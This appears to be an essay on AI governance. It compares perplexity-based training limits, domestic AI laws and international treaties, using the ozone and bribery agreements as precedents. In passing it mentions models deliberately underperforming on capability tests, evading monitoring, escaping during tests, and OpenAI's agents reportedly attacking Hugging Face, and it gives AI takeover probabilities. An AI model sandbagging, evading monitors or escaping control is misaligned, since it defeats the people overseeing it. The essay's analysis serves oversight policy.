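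Losses per token are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. A company that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens would report a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 1,600 would report 0.63 and appear to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Countries could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the company. They would also need to agree on the test text, since a model may be better at predicting computer code than news.

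More seriously, loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself.

A model's loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

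Developers could also cheat easily. A company near the limit would want a bad score, unlike in most tests, where a company wants a good score and needs some skill to get one. Kaplan thinks the company could change its training to worsen the score while barely reducing the model's real ability. A neutral data centre would not prevent this, because it would accurately measure the worsened score.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers held at the limit could use the time to find better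 training methods.

OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived in that period, but monitoring only the loss under a treaty would have shown almost no progress. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and wants every frontier developer to publish its scores.

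In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov warns that it might not hold, especially since companies under a limit would put all their effort into the stages the limit doesn't cover.

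Perplexity is therefore worth including in a declaration because a sudden fall could prompt questions, but a limit based on it alone would be easy to avoid. Kaplan also wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A partner would find these harder to check, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, and research speed also depends on people and organisation.

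Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures that are closer to ordinary accounts: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. An inspector could check the last figure against data-centre logs, so a chip registry would make it much more credible.

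Even a company that agrees to an outside assessment may not let the assessor publish the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government reading the assessment would have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

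Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations ongoing access to its systems and data, similar to the access its own risk teams have. If the United States and a partner country jointly approved one of those organisations, its staff could examine the full evidence and report only whether the company's declared figures were correct. This would give the partner a say in who checked the figures without showing it the evidence.

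## Does starting at home bring an agreement closer or delay it?

Britain wants international principles before a national AI law, while California passed its law without waiting for an international agreement. The United States has also legislated first on other global problems. It outlawed bribery of foreign officials in 1977 and banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978. International agreements followed, but the one on ozone took nine years and the one on bribery took twenty.

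### Who wants which order

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to lead an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

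MIRI doesn't oppose domestic rules, and its draft treaty comes with a list of steps the United States could take today, such as having AI companies confidentially brief key officials and setting up a government team to assess models. But Scher and colleagues think only a global halt can deal with the danger, because an uncontrolled superintelligence built in any country would threaten all the others.

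More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies want national and international work to happen at the same time. They published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes it as saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

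The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Anthropic had gone further in June by calling for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026).

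The case for relying on American rules alone depends on the American lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts that lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and algorithms. The group would start with domestic limits and widen them into an agreement as early as possible. It thinks domestic limits could gain at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an agreement could gain years or even decades. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both.

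In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that neither national rules nor international agreements can control AI development worldwide, because the methods are public, the chips are for sale, and governments break agreements that go too far against their interests. Koonin still wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents for a government body to read in confidence. Koonin also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems.

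Koonin's main example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers in a way that outsiders couldn't distinguish from weather forecasting. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold and far below the American one, but well above the limit in MIRI's draft. Undetectable projects of this size are therefore a serious problem for a treaty as strict as MIRI's, but a smaller one for an agreement about the largest training runs.

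### What a country gains by going first

*Radical Optionality* argues that governments need a long time to build institutions that can govern AI, so those that wait for certainty may start too late. The AI Futures Project suggests practising on a small scale now. In one trial, developers would use 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Auditors would learn which details companies have good reason to withhold, and whether the research made models safer or mostly made them more capable.

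Domestic rules also give negotiators a draft to work from. In MIRI's staged path to a treaty, the United States and China first exchange confidential disclosures about their most important AI systems, then offer the same reporting forms to other countries. A government that already collects this information from its developers could fill in the forms immediately, while others would first have to pass a law to collect it.

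The rules may reduce danger even if no treaty follows. AI Futures Project gives an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A legal limit on the risk each company may take lowers this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these numbers, but it wants an international agreement as well as domestic limits because the remaining risk would still be far too high.

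### Will rivals gain and companies leave?

Koonin calls regulation that slows Western developers but not others "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". How much this objection matters depends on what the rule requires. Publishing a safety framework barely shortens a lead of four to eight months. A 30-day government review would delay each release by a month, but the delays wouldn't accumulate if the developer kept training its next model during the review.

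A limit on training would use up some of the American lead. AI Futures Project replies that the limit would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and steal. American developers can't yet keep out hackers backed by a foreign state, so a company that raced ahead might lose its best model to China soon after finishing it. A company that improved its security while training more slowly might end up with a larger lead. If China still came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. This assumes that American officials would know how close China was, which they might not.

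Companies might also move abroad. Koonin points out that banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work across countries or release its models openly. Koonin gives no example of a developer that has done this to escape regulation.

Frontier developers would also find it hard to leave because they need enormous data centres, advanced chips that the United States can refuse to export, and customers in the countries that regulate them. The EU's and New York's rules apply to models offered there, wherever the developer trained them. OpenAI has said that California's law should go further, which suggests that it isn't preparing to leave, although this is weaker evidence because the law costs it very little. A developer is more likely to move part of its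 work, such as its riskiest experiments, to a foreign subsidiary. Legislators could prevent this by placing the duty on whoever controls the model, wherever the computers are.

### Will weak rules stick and give false comfort?

AI Futures Project warns that a badly run system of risk assessments could displace rules that are harder to cheat. Existing thresholds could likewise displace stricter ones in an agreement. The American state laws apply from 10^26 training operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. If governments adopted the American figure because companies already used it, the agreement would miss nearly every training run that MIRI wants to stop.

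The ozone treaty suggests that a weak first agreement can be strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Soon after it took effect in 1989, new evidence led governments to start revising it, and a cut of 85 per cent or a complete phase-out looked likely, according to Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*. The protocol provided for such revisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which makes that rule easier to weaken than to strengthen.

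Disclosure could also make the public feel safer than it is. Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", and that policies claiming to control AI everywhere would create an illusion of safety. But disclosure can also alarm people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The disclosure laws didn't bring this about, since California's officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Koonin's warning applies to a law that requires reassuring documents but not reports of the incidents that would worry people.

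### The aerosol ban and the ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. Its Environmental Protection Agency banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark took similar action.

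These bans reduced world CFC production only temporarily. By 1986, production of the two main CFCs had nearly returned to its 1974 peak, as other uses made up for the decline in aerosols (Nangle 1989, *Stratospheric Ozone*).

The bans did more for diplomacy. According to Capital Chemist, countries that had given up CFC aerosols wanted others to do the same, while the European Community resisted a total ban. In 1985, 43 countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which called for joint research and further talks but set no limits on CFCs. The American ban also encouraged companies to develop substitutes. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, later supported the treaty partly because it could sell its alternatives in Europe.

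The threat of a second American rule added pressure for a treaty. In 1980, the EPA found that CFCs from refrigeration and other products endangered the public, so the Clean Air Act required it to regulate them. When it didn't, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. In a settlement, the agency agreed to decide on domestic limits. David Doniger, an NRDC lawyer, says in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that the Reagan administration knew American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs unless other countries signed a treaty.

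Doniger's side brought the lawsuit and has reason to stress its importance. Resources for the Future, a research institute, instead credits three changes between 1985 and 1987: better scientific evidence, public alarm at the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and affordable substitutes. These accounts are compatible, because the lawsuit gave American companies a reason to want a treaty and the substitutes made the treaty affordable for them.

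The Montreal Protocol's benefits also far exceeded its costs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) reproduces the EPA's estimates of its effects on the United States, in 1985 dollars.

| | United States acts alone | All countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefits | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

The United States would have gained 38 per cent of the benefits of a treaty by acting alone, at the same cost as under the treaty. Starting at home was therefore worthwhile whatever other countries did, although a treaty was worth far more.

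AI risk resembles ozone depletion in some respects. Each developer that stops its agents from escaping during tests removes part of the danger to everyone else, much as each tonne of CFCs kept out of the air protects some ozone. Loss of control over a superintelligence would be different, because a single developer outside the rules could cause it. A country that acted alone might then get far less than 38 per cent of the benefit. Companies also have no obvious substitute that would let them give up more capable models as cheaply as they gave up CFCs.

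The United States tried the opposite order with climate policy. It signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, before Congress had agreed to any limits on greenhouse gases. The Senate had already voted unanimously against accepting such limits if they harmed the economy or left out developing countries. Signing first did not create support at home. Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry out the protocol, and the United States never ratified it. Sunstein attributes the different outcomes of the Kyoto and Montreal protocols mainly to costs and benefits, since Kyoto looked expensive for the United States and seemed to offer it little in return. A government that expects large economic and military gains from AI would see a treaty that halted training as more like Kyoto than Montreal, because it would have to give up those gains.

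### The bribery law and its twenty-year wait

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. According to *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017), several senators thought the law would give the United States more leverage to win an international agreement. But in Germany, Britain and other rich countries, companies could still legally bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. In a US government survey published in 1981, more than 30 per cent of responding companies with foreign business said the law had caused American firms to lose business abroad.

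Other governments were not persuaded. Talks at the United Nations failed amid Cold War disputes and arguments over payments to South Africa's apartheid government. Members of the world trade system refused to treat bribery as a trade issue. In *Bribery Beyond Borders*, Wirz recalls that one businessman called the law's supporters "pip-squeak moralists".

The law survived partly because successive administrations hardly enforced it. Prosecutors and regulators brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, which kept the cost to American business low. Meanwhile, General Electric and some other large companies decided they would do better if foreign competitors had to follow the same rule, and lobbied for an agreement. Congress again demanded one in 1988.

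Conditions abroad changed in the 1990s. Economists showed how much bribery harmed poor countries, and the World Bank, which had treated corruption as a political matter outside its mandate, began to oppose it in 1996. Corruption scandals at home also made it awkward for European governments to defend bribery abroad. On December 17, 1997, the United States and 32 other countries signed an anti-bribery convention negotiated through the OECD, according to the *Statement on Signing the International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998).

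The agreement then strengthened the American law. American prosecutors could pursue foreign companies with help from those companies' governments, so enforcement no longer put American firms at such a disadvantage. The United States brought 428 cases in the next twenty years, and seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Most other signatories did much less, and Brewster found in earlier research that well over half had never prosecuted one of their own people or companies for foreign bribery.

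The same law failed to spread through the World Trade Organization, which still had almost no rules on corruption when Brewster wrote. This was partly because other countries wanted better access to the American market in return, and American negotiators would not offer it. A domestic law can make a government's request more credible, but other governments may still want something in return. For AI, that could be access to advanced chips, as in Belfield's plan to sell them only to states that pass inspection.

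In both the ozone and bribery cases, companies that faced costs from rules at home wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Today's state AI laws may cost developers too little to have this effect. Even California's maximum fine is trivial to a large developer, so large developers would gain little if China adopted the same law. A costly American rule would give developers a much stronger reason to seek an agreement, though also a stronger reason to lobby for repeal.

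We can't tell from these two histories how often domestic law leads to an agreement. Both are well known because they ended in treaties, and people are less likely to study laws that no other country copied.

### Is there enough time?

An international agreement would come in 2034, nine years after California's 2025 law, if it took as long as the ozone treaty, and in 2045 if it took as long as the bribery convention.

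AI forecasters expect large changes much sooner. In August 2026, members of AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In November, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. All the members who wrote the update think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. This is one group's judgement and could be wrong by years. But if it is roughly right, the year that domestic limits might gain would not cover a nine-year wait.

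Delay would also make an agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect more chips to spread to more places. They also assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would shrink it almost 20,000-fold over nine years. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 5 × 10^21, only two and a half times as much as GPT-2 took in 2019. The trend may not last nine years, but even half that time would bring today's frontier abilities within reach of many more developers.

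Negotiation itself need not take nine or twenty years. Talks on binding CFC limits resumed in December 1986 and produced a treaty the following September. Governments had spent most of the earlier years waiting for evidence, substitutes and public pressure. Pressure can build faster with AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel within two months.

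Inspection tools may take longer to develop than a treaty takes to negotiate. If governments began now on the five years of work estimated in the Oxford-led study, they could sign limits in 2027 on what data centres compute and still be unable to verify them until the early 2030s. They therefore have good reason to start the work at once, as the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked, whether they prefer to begin with national laws or with a treaty.

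### Writing national laws that leave room for an agreement

Legislators can make a later agreement easier without knowing what it will say. The table lists provisions they could add to a national law.

| Provision | How it would help | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government before a large training run | The government could pass the notice on to its partners | MIRI's staged plan, in which the United States and China notify each other of major runs |
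| Standard forms, with separate compute figures for each stage of training | Each country could calculate totals by the same method | MIRI's plan for reporting forms that other countries can adopt |
| Permission to share confidential reports with foreign regulators that protect them | Officials wouldn't need a new law to exchange information | EU AI Act |
| Equal duties for foreign developers that sell in the country | Domestic companies would have less to fear from competitors | US bribery law, which covers foreign companies listed on American exchanges |
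| Regular reviews that can tighten the rules | A weak first version would be easier to replace | Montreal Protocol |
| A ban on secret data centres | Partners would have less reason to suspect hidden training | MIRI and AI Futures Project both want governments to prevent hidden computing capacity |

A law could also tie its stricter duties to what other countries do. In December 1987, for example, the EPA proposed CFC limits that would apply only after governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, said that if the United States imposed the limits on its own, some countries might decide they didn't need to join. A spokesman for Senator John Chafee objected that a delay in ratification would leave the United States with no new controls. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported both views.

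AI Futures Project proposes a more flexible version, in which the United States would set a maximum level of risk for its developers, tightening the limit if China adopted similar rules and loosening it if China sped up. The group would also reserve some duties for an agreement. American developers would publish their safety research now, but would publish all their AI research only if other countries did too, since otherwise they would give away their methods without getting anything in return.

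A sensible law would require incident reports, outside audits and secure testing from the start, because they burden developers relatively little and protect people at home whatever China does. A cap on training is a heavier burden, so it could take effect when a partner country accepted the same cap and allowed inspectors to check it. The law should state what evidence would suspend the cap, such as a refused inspection or a large amount of unexplained computing time on AI chips, so that officials couldn't lift it merely by claiming that China was cheating.
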